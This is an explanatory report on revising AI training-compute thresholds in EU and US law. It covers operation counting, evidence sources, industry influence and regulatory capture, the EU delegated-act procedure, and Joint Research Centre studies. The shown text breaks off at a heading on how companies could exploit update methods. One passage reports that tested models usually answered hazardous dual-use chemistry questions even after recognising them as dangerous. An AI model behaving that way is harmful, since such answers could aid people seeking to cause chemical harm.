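# Expert evidence and industry influence in revising AI thresholds

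## What an AI threshold is and why revising it takes evidence

An AI threshold is a legal cut-off above which an AI model, or the company that built it, carries extra duties. Most thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train the model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models, and the largest must also assess the dangers and explain how they manage them. Developers below it are mostly exempt from these duties.

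AI thresholds go out of date quickly. As chips get faster, budgets grow and training methods improve, a threshold that covered a handful of models in one year may cover dozens a few years later, or miss dangerous models that fall below it. It then has to be revised, which requires knowing what models above and below it can do. Employees of the regulated companies know the most about this, so regulators need their knowledge, but the companies have a financial interest in where the threshold is set.

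### Counting operations

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. A computer repeatedly runs data through the model, works out how far off the output is, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Nearly all of them today are floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, so the usual unit is the FLOP.

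*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives a worked example. One Nvidia A100 processor can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or about 4,400 chips running for twelve weeks. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 in the same time would take about 44,000 chips. Real training runs need more, because no chip works at top speed all the time. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would take about twenty months to grow from the EU threshold to the American one.

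People disagree about which computation should count toward a threshold. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers refine a model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The EU AI Act's drafters wanted to count all of this, along with the computation spent on generating artificial training data, and legislators in California and New York also count later refinement. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking computation to performance measures pre-training, and that later steps usually add about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest case they knew. Those shares date from 2024, before developers put much more computation into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also report that refinement can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute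 would. A regulator can therefore change which models a threshold covers by changing the counting rule, even if the number stays the same.

### Why lawmakers chose a number they can know early

Lawmakers are worried about danger, and training compute is only a rough guide to it. The great advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before a training run starts and calculate it before anyone outside the company uses the model. Developers can't test a model's abilities until it exists or count its users until it is on the market. If the duties include testing a model before release, the trigger has to come before that testing.

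Heim and Koessler list other reasons for basing thresholds on computation. Scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how models improve as they grow, link more computation to fewer errors, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. The amount of computation is easy to work out, and the company that rents out the computers can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. Using less computation to stay under the threshold generally produces a weaker model, which defeats the purpose. Because computation costs money, a high threshold spares small firms.

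Even so, Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it only as a first filter, with notification and testing required above the threshold and the test results determining which precautions a developer must take. Article 51 of the EU AI Act has some of this structure. A general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also put a model in that class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, regardless of the model's training compute.

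### The thresholds and who may change them

| Threshold | Legal source and status | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51; applies since August 2025 | The European Commission, by delegated act |
| More than 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110 of 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | The Secretary of Commerce could, while the order stood |
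| More than 10^26 operations | California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 | The state legislature; the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations |
| More than 10^26 operations | New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state legislature; a new state office may recommend changes from 2028 |

A delegated act is a rule by which the Commission amends non-essential parts of an EU law, subject to objection by Parliament or the Council. The Commission can therefore change its threshold without a new law. In New York, by contrast, only legislators can change the 10^26 figure, because it is part of the statutory definition of a "frontier model". The New York State Senate's text of the amended act does give the new office inside the Department of Financial Services power to make implementing rules. California's Department of Technology can only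 advise, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

California and New York both combine a computation threshold with a test of company size. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report, and if its corporate group also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must publish a full safety framework. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original act instead covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computation for a single model and more than $100 million in all. An amendment replaced those figures with California's revenue test. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened for the large developers. Illinois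 adopted the same 10^26 threshold in July 2026.

The federal government has switched to a different kind of threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, contains no compute figure and instead directs officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This threshold measures an ability directly, which compute figures cannot do. But it covers only one kind of danger, it imposes no duty on companies, and the public cannot see where it is set.

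### Catching too much and too little

A threshold is over-inclusive if it catches models that do not warrant the duties, and under-inclusive if it misses models that do.

Suppose that in 2029 a mid-sized company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations. By then such a run may be ordinary, and the model no better than several that anyone can download. The EU presumption would still apply to it, so the threshold would catch too much. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) counts only a handful of models above the higher American threshold of 10^26 operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth would not prove that the threshold catches too much, because all of those models might be dangerous.

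Distillation can cause the opposite error, leaving a capable model below the threshold. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation. The first version of New York's act covered such models. The final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so a distilled model that stayed below 10^26 operations would fall outside the law however capable it was. The copy of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

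A model can also gain ability after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model trained with 10^24 operations may match the single-attempt performance of one trained with 10^26 if it works longer on each answer, or produces many answers and chooses among them. Ansari still regards training compute as a useful first screen.

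Better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper computation brings smaller firms over the threshold, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless. Both are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler add two considerations from outside the industry: how many people are able and willing to misuse AI, and how well society can withstand an attack. No formula combines these factors. A regulator who lowers the threshold needs evidence that models below the current one can do serious harm, and a regulator who raises it needs evidence that models above the current one cannot.

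### Who supplies the evidence

Expert panels are one source of evidence. Governments appoint outside scientists to judge evidence and give advice, as the EU has done with the scientific panel under the AI Act. Panel members can be independent of the companies, but they usually depend on others for access to the strongest models.

Governments test models themselves. The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national measurement agency NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) notes that it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It produces some of its evidence with companies. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, worked with CAISI to develop 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, then ran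 roughly 30 leading models through them. The models were right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds of the time. They usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Results like these link particular models to a particular hazard. To use them to revise a compute threshold, a regulator would also have to compare the scores with the models' training compute, which leading developers seldom publish.

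Public consultations, in which an authority invites comments from anyone, bring in academics, campaigners and small firms as well as the large developers. They are good at revealing objections and side effects but weaker as a source of measurements, because respondents choose what to send.

Developers hold most of the measurements, including operation counts, internal safety test results and records of what went wrong. Laws now require them to report some of this to governments. From 2028, Illinois will go further by requiring large developers to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

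### Information asymmetry

Every regulator faces what economists call information asymmetry, in which one side knows far more than the other about the matter at issue. A car maker knows its engines better than a safety inspector does, but the inspector can buy the car and crash it. AI regulators often cannot obtain the strongest models this way, because developers use them internally before releasing them, and release some late or never. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the models most relevant to where a threshold should lie. A company can also practice strategic disclosure, releasing results that make the threshold look too low and withholding results that make it look too high.

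New York's legislators found that some developers' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent and insufficient, so they made disclosure compulsory. Under the amended RAISE Act, a large developer must send the state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and a developer may black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes. The law therefore gives the office more of the information that companies hold, but it does much less to help a university researcher who wants to argue that 10^26 is the wrong threshold.

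The public knows even less at the federal level. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classification gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice or consultation. Officials finalised the voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it.

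### Participation and capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic statement of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, offering votes and money in return for things only the state can give, such as barriers against new competitors. One of his test cases was a set of numerical limits, the maximum weights that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. He explained them partly by the influence of the farmers who used trucks and the railways that competed with trucking. On this view, capture can also produce stricter rules. A large AI developer already above a threshold might gain from lowering it, because smaller rivals would then bear the same costs.

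Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), define capture more strictly, as the process or result by which regulation is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward that of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a replacement, from weak capture, where the industry has weakened the rules but the public still gains from having them.

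Ordinary participation falls outside both definitions. A company that answers a consultation, hands over test data or argues openly that a threshold is too low is doing what regulators ask of it, and it may be right. A company's support for a rule doesn't establish its motive. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and Crowell & Moring read its conduct as a sign that the industry may be conforming to the states' emerging standard. OpenAI's support could reflect concern for safety, a wish for one set of rules instead of fifty, or both. New York's large developers will pay the running costs of the office that supervises them, in shares that the state sets. The office's dependence on this money deserves watching, but a compulsory charge does not by itself give developers control over the office.

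To establish regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic has to identify the public interest, then show that the industry acted to move the rule and that the rule moved away from the public interest as a result. For an AI threshold, the critic therefore needs an independent estimate of the right number, and the companies hold much of the evidence for one.

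## Changing the EU's 10^25 threshold: what the Commission must show

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold without a new law, which makes the EU a useful case for studying what evidence is needed to show that an AI threshold is wrong. Under the AI Act, the Commission may change the number only for a specified reason and must consult specified people, but it can choose what evidence to use. EU judges also expect careful fact-finding and published reasons. The number has stayed at 10^25 since the Act entered into force in August 2024, although governments and scientists have pressed for a change.

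The threshold now matters more to providers, the Act's term for companies that put models on the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers also cover models below the threshold, but providers of models above it have more duties that they could breach.

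### The legal ground for a new number

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The provision refers to technological developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission may also add benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and other indicators.

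In Article 51(3), "shall" creates a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when that duty arises. The article sets no deadline, formula or timetable for reviews. Other parts of the Act are stricter. In answers that ITM (2025) reproduces, the Commission acknowledges that it must review the list of high-risk AI uses every year. In the same answer, it says it can adapt the compute threshold but mentions no yearly review of it.

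The two examples in Article 51(3) can justify moving the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the leading models. Article 51(3) does not specify which aim the threshold serves, although the phrase "state of the art" suggests the second.

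### Leading models or dangerous models

The Act's preamble explains the threshold in *Recital 111*, which the European Commission reproduces. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" and training compute as one of several approximations of a model's capabilities. It also states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

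The definition and the request for strong predictors support different revisions. The definition is relative, so a model that was among the best in 2024 can drop out of the class by 2026 because other models have overtaken it. But the model is no less dangerous, and if it could help someone write malicious software in 2024, it still can. However, if anyone can now download an equally capable model for free, putting heavy duties on one more provider may protect nobody.

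To justify raising the threshold to 10^26 by the relative definition, the Commission would have to show that models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations no longer match the most advanced models, which it could do by comparing benchmark scores. To justify the change by risk, it would have to show that those models cannot do serious harm, for instance by testing how much they help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Harm is much harder to rule out, because a model that fails a test may succeed with a better prompt or further training.

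Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a relative threshold set at 10^25 in August 2024 would have reached roughly 2.5 × 10^26 by December 2026.

The Commission has leaned toward the relative view, saying in a published Q&A that an update should ensure the threshold continues to single out the most advanced models. The Commission could adjust the value, add thresholds, or both. An additional threshold might use something other than training compute, since the recital suggests considering how a provider will put a model on the market and how many users the model may affect. The Commission has also paid for technical work on the question. European Commission (2025) describes six reports by outside experts, one of them on compute thresholds.

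The Act does not require the Commission to prove that any model has caused harm, run a minimum number of tests, follow the scientific panel's advice, or publish the training compute of the models it has examined. Under the recital, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, should engage with scientists, industry, civil society and other experts. Industry is therefore a legitimate source of evidence, but the recital does not specify how much weight any group's views should get.

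### Evidence about single models

The Commission has more detailed instructions for judging one model at a time. If it wants to designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute, it must consider seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists in full:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used for training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
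- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

These criteria indicate what lawmakers considered relevant to systemic risk, so the Commission could draw on them to defend a new number, though they don't govern a change to the 10^25 figure. Most concern a model's size, abilities or popularity, and none directly measures the damage a model could do. The criterion on inputs and outputs also refers to separate state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of model, so the Commission could argue that one figure shouldn't cover both a chatbot and a model trained on DNA.

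Providers already have a way to dispute their classification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or it learns that the model will. With the notice, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, these arguments should rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

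Article 52 also lets a provider request reassessment if the Commission has designated its model individually. The provider must wait at least six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons.

This procedure should help the Commission judge whether the threshold covers too many models. The Commission receives notices about models above the threshold, and a run of successful objections from providers of models just above 10^25 would be good evidence that the threshold is too low. It receives no comparable stream of notices about models below the threshold, whose providers have strong reasons not to disclose unexpected abilities. Unless its officials seek out information about those models, they will learn more about models the threshold covers needlessly than about models it misses.

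The notices have a weakness in that they rely on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on these declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including figures for compute use and test results. If the Commission cannot check operation counts, it cannot establish how well they predict ability, so verification matters for revising the threshold as well as for enforcement.

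Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. With such a list, outsiders could at least count the models in the class and compare their public test scores.

### From draft to law

The European Commission's *Article 97*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, sets out the procedure for a delegated act. The Commission must first consult experts designated by each member state, under the EU institutions' April 2016 agreement on law-making. That agreement also commits the Commission to an impact assessment when it expects a delegated act to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. The Commission decides whether a new compute threshold would have such effects, but a change that moved dozens of models into or out of the class with the heaviest obligations would be hard to call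 insignificant.

National governments can also try to influence a change through the European AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives. According to the European Commission, the Board's tasks include discussing draft delegated acts. The Board can advise on these acts but cannot veto them.

Once the Commission adopts the act, it must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either can stop it by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner. An act notified at the start of January 2027 would normally enter into force in April, or in July after an extension.

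Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject the Commission's delegated act as a whole, so they cannot change the threshold it sets. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, which France and Germany could not reach on their own. The Commission is therefore in a strong position once it has decided on a change.

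The Commission holds the power to change the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024, and the power renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either institution may also revoke it at any time, though acts already in force would remain valid. Nine months before the five years end, in autumn 2028, the Commission must report on how it has used the power.

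The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by itself because its delegated power covers the thresholds, benchmarks and indicators in Article 51, along with the criteria in Annex XIII. That power does not extend to the terms on which a provider may contest its classification. Parliament and the Council would therefore have to amend the Act to adopt proposed reforms such as deleting the word "exceptionally" from Article 52 or lightening the provider's burden of proof.

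### What a court would ask

A company or government that objects to a new threshold can challenge the delegated act in the EU courts. The leading case on how those courts treat technical decisions is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) decided in September 2002.

The dispute was about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The Council banned this use in 1998 because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make a related human medicine useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined the evidence behind an earlier Danish ban and concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Pfizer, the manufacturer, argued that the Council had no scientific basis for overriding its advisers.

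Pfizer lost. The judges held that a scientific committee's opinion does not bind the EU institutions, but that an institution departing from one must give specific reasons of a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's. The Council met this standard because it had relied on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports from other expert bodies. The judges also said that the role of scientists is to assess how large a risk is, while the institutions, which answer to voters and governments, decide how much risk society should accept.

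The court also limited its own role in reviewing decisions that depend on complex scientific assessments. Judges look for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion, rather than replacing the institution's view with their own. But they still require the institution to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially.

In a court case about the AI Act's threshold, the Commission would have to show what evidence it considered and how that evidence led to its choice. The judge would not decide whether 10^26 is a better number than 10^25. If the scientific panel had advised keeping 10^25 and the Commission raised it anyway, the Commission would have to respond to the panel's analysis with technical reasons, and could not rely on a press release about competitiveness.

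*Pfizer* also helps a Commission that wants to lower the threshold. The court accepted that authorities may act before they have conclusive proof of danger, if the risk has some scientific support and is more than conjecture. Test results showing that several models below 10^25 gave substantial help with a cyberattack would probably be enough, even if no attack had taken place, but a general worry that small models are getting better probably would not. The comparison is imperfect because the Council was banning a product outright, while a lower AI threshold would only add duties for some models.

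Private claimants can challenge a change to the threshold in court only if they show that it concerns them directly. A company newly covered by a lower threshold could probably sue, because the change would directly affect its legal position. Campaigners who thought a higher threshold dangerous usually could not, though a member state or the European Parliament could sue instead. The Commission therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit from industry when it lowers the threshold than from the public when it raises it.

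### Pressure for a higher number

The push for revision became public in the summer of 2025. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the regulatory burden on their own firms. Experts including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, which would let providers show that a model above the threshold should not be classed as systemic.

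Both groups wanted a revision, but their reasons have different legal weight. Easing the burden on local firms is not among the grounds in Article 51(3), so a Commission that raised the number for that reason alone would risk a legal challenge. It could lawfully adopt the same number if it showed that models just above 10^25 no longer reflected the state of the art. The official reasons will be technical either way, so anyone judging whether economic interests drove a change would have to look at the quality of the technical case.

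Unlike raising the threshold, a rebuttal mechanism makes the provider, which has the data, supply the proof. It also means the Commission does not have to exempt a whole group of models based on evidence about a few. Article 52 already contains a narrow version. Bengio and the others may have wanted something broader or easier to use, which would probably take an amendment to the Act. The drawback is that providers choose which test results to submit, so officials would need to be able to run their own tests.

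### How the revision stalled

According to Bertuzzi, the Commission intended to brief national governments on its plan at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. The Board did not meet that month. The European Commission lists the Board's next meeting as 24 October, and the summary in ERTICO's *AI strategy and implementation of the AI Act* mentions an update on the first months of the rules for general-purpose models. Officials may have discussed the threshold as part of that update, but the summary doesn't mention it or any plan to change it.

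In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify parts of the AI Act. The proposal could have included a new threshold. Bertuzzi had reported that summer that the Commission preferred to handle the threshold separately, since it could change the number on its own.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 suggested that the revision was still under consideration. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on MLex's account of the note, reports that the year's priorities included a review of the compute threshold. The first item on the list was a procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines. The Commission set aside work on systemic-risk criteria, energy reporting and codes of practice, though it was unclear whether it had ruled out adopting those measures in 2026.

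If "systemic-risk criteria" refers to Annex XIII, as seems likely, the Commission chose to review the 10^25 threshold before the broader list of criteria that might replace or supplement it. This is quicker, but it means relying longer on training compute, which is only one approximation among several under the recital.

By April the Commission still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, and that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. If the forecast is right, it is strong evidence for an update under the relative definition, since tens of models can hardly all be among the most advanced, but it doesn't show whether those models are dangerous. Bertuzzi also saw a tension between keeping rules up to date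 and keeping them predictable. A company that has planned a training run around one threshold has reason to want it to stay the same, even if the company would have chosen a different one.

The Digital Omnibus became Regulation 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes changes including later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans on sexual deepfakes and wider supervisory powers for the AI Office, but none to the compute threshold. The official consolidated text still has 10^25 in Article 51, and the amended Article 97 keeps the Commission's power to change it on the same terms as before.

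The Commission therefore began enforcing the rules in August 2026 with the original threshold, and no draft delegated act or public consultation on a new one had appeared by early December. The Board met again on 17 September, with an agenda that covered enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance, according to the commentator Brinsa (2026) in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*. On 18 November, according to Uuk, the Board heard a review of technological developments and discussed how to work with the scientific panel. Neither account mentions the threshold.

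Uuk reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and how their precautions have changed since. The Commission could learn a good deal from the answers about what the strongest models can do. The answers will be less useful for setting the threshold, because the dispute is about models close to 10^25 and those companies' leading models are probably far above it.

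## The Joint Research Centre studies: how to show that a threshold catches too much or too little

The most detailed technical case for changing the EU's 10^25 threshold comes from six expert reports that the European Commission paid for. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, organised the reports and published them in 2025. Fifteen outside experts worked on them between September 2024 and June 2025, and the Commission drew on the results for its July 2025 guidelines for providers. The reports give their authors' views and don't bind the Commission.

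*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Lennart Heim, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler.

The study acknowledges that much of its guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. Among the developers of reasoning models, it notes, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods. Independent experts hired by a regulator therefore still had to get part of their evidence from the industry.

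### Two ways of counting operations

A regulator can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the chip actually achieves. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other's results.

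Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second and take 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the total that Erben and colleagues give for this model. At 20% it would take 134 days. An outsider who knows the size of the cluster and the training dates, but not the utilisation, could be wrong about the total by a factor of up to three.

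The other method uses the model's design:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so each token takes about 2.4 trillion operations. The total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations implies that Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation, which allows for the extra work that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

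By either calculation, Llama 3.1 405B is about four times over the EU threshold and well under the American one.

The hardware method works with any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets. However, it cannot separate the operations that count toward the threshold from others running on the same chips. The parameter method can separate them, but it requires the model's design and the size of its training data, which developers guard closely. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation but would require providers to report both figures so that officials can compare them.

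### What the margin of error means near the line

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods using 23 estimates from the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work had found at most about a twofold difference.

Suppose one method puts a model at 0.9 × 10^25 operations and the other at 1.26 × 10^25. The provider would owe the heavier duties only under the second method. Erben and colleagues would settle this with the geometric mean of the two figures, the square root of their product, which is 1.06 × 10^25 and puts the model over the threshold. But the annex to the same study uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the figures differ. For estimates of 0.85 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it. A regulator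 would have to choose one formula before the first dispute, since any provider near the threshold will argue for whichever one exempts it.

The 1.4-fold margin matters much less for deciding where to set the threshold. At the growth rates Erben and colleagues report, training compute grows by that much in less than three months, and they propose a tenfold change.

### Which operations to include

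The choice of what to count can change the total far more than the choice of method. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each good move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Leaving out the search would make its total more than 500 times smaller.

Erben and colleagues would count all computation that adjusts the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to that model, such as AlphaGo Zero's search. They would leave out abandoned experiments and artificial data that other models could reuse, though the AI Act's drafters would include such data. Techniques that together take less than 20% of the total would not need detailed tracking. Their measurement guidance builds on rules published by the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers.

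Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, think that such narrow counting encourages gaming. They worry most about distillation, where the Forum's rules do not count the computation spent training the larger "teacher" model. Erben and colleagues would also leave it out when the teacher no longer changes. Casper and colleagues would count it, along with abandoned experiments, and would have developers submit itemised accounts that officials can audit. They would exempt free, openly available models and data, as well as work done only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues oppose an exemption for safety work because safety training can also make a model more capable.

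Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. A counting rule that leaves out the compute used for the existing model could therefore help some developers as much as raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The counting rule gets less public attention than the threshold, and industry has already written one version of it.

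### Choosing a number that lasts

Erben and colleagues think the threshold should single out the most advanced models and should not track a fixed level of ability. They suggest covering the top 10 to 20. A regulator would then set the number in three steps:

- decide how many of the most compute-intensive models to cover, after studying the market;
- project how much training compute will grow before the next review, so that the threshold still covers about that many models at the end of the period;
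- check that the regulator has enough staff and money to assess them.

Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. To keep pace, a threshold reviewed twice a year would have to roughly double at each review. Over three years it would grow 64-fold at the lower rate and 125-fold at the higher one, so a threshold of 10^25 would rise to between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27. A small difference in the yearly rate thus becomes a twofold difference in the threshold after three years, which is a good reason to review it often.

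The study's own recommendation has aged in the same way. If growth has continued at that pace, a threshold of 10^26 set in October 2025 would need to be about 5 to 6.5 × 10^26 by December 2026 to cover the same share of leading models.

Two developments could break the method. Developers might stop training larger models and instead improve existing ones with extra training that uses little compute. One such step for Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training. Or better algorithms might cut the compute needed for a given ability faster than compute budgets grow, and the threshold would then have to fall. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of the first in 2025 and considered the second more pressing. Measuring algorithmic progress at the largest scale is too expensive for most outsiders,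 so only the largest developers will have this evidence unless regulators run experiments too. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for their own.

The step on regulator capacity is practical, but Article 51(3) makes the state of the art the reason for changing the threshold and does not mention the size of the AI Office. If officials raise the threshold because they can't assess more models, a company that wants it higher has a reason to lobby against the AI Office's budget.

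### How many models are above the line

The case for raising the threshold rests mostly on counts of models, which are easier to collect than evidence of danger. Pistillo and Villalobos report that on 30 December 2024, Epoch AI's database listed about 20 models above 10^25 operations and none above 10^26. In the two years since, some models have passed 10^26.

Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to forecast the number of models above the 10^25 threshold at three dates, the last in August 2026. Their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. As late as April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months, so the lower part of the range looks closer to what happened. The upper end is about 80 times the lower end, so a regulator cannot use the forecast to decide how many staff to hire.

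Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how much computing power would be available for AI up to 2028 and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. They found that the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year. The number stays roughly stable if the threshold moves with the largest model:

| Threshold relative to the largest model at the time | Models caught each year (median) |
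|---|---|
| About a third of its training compute | 7 |
| A tenth | 15 |
| About a thirtieth | 21–22 |

A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would therefore cover about as many models as Erben and colleagues want. Kumar and Manning put wide margins around these medians, and the pattern they rely on predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning. Their forecast supports a moving threshold if the regulator wants a steady workload.

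### Three ways to update, and how companies could exploit each

Erben and colleagues compare three methods of keeping the number current, and they expect companies to use strategic disclosure against all of them.

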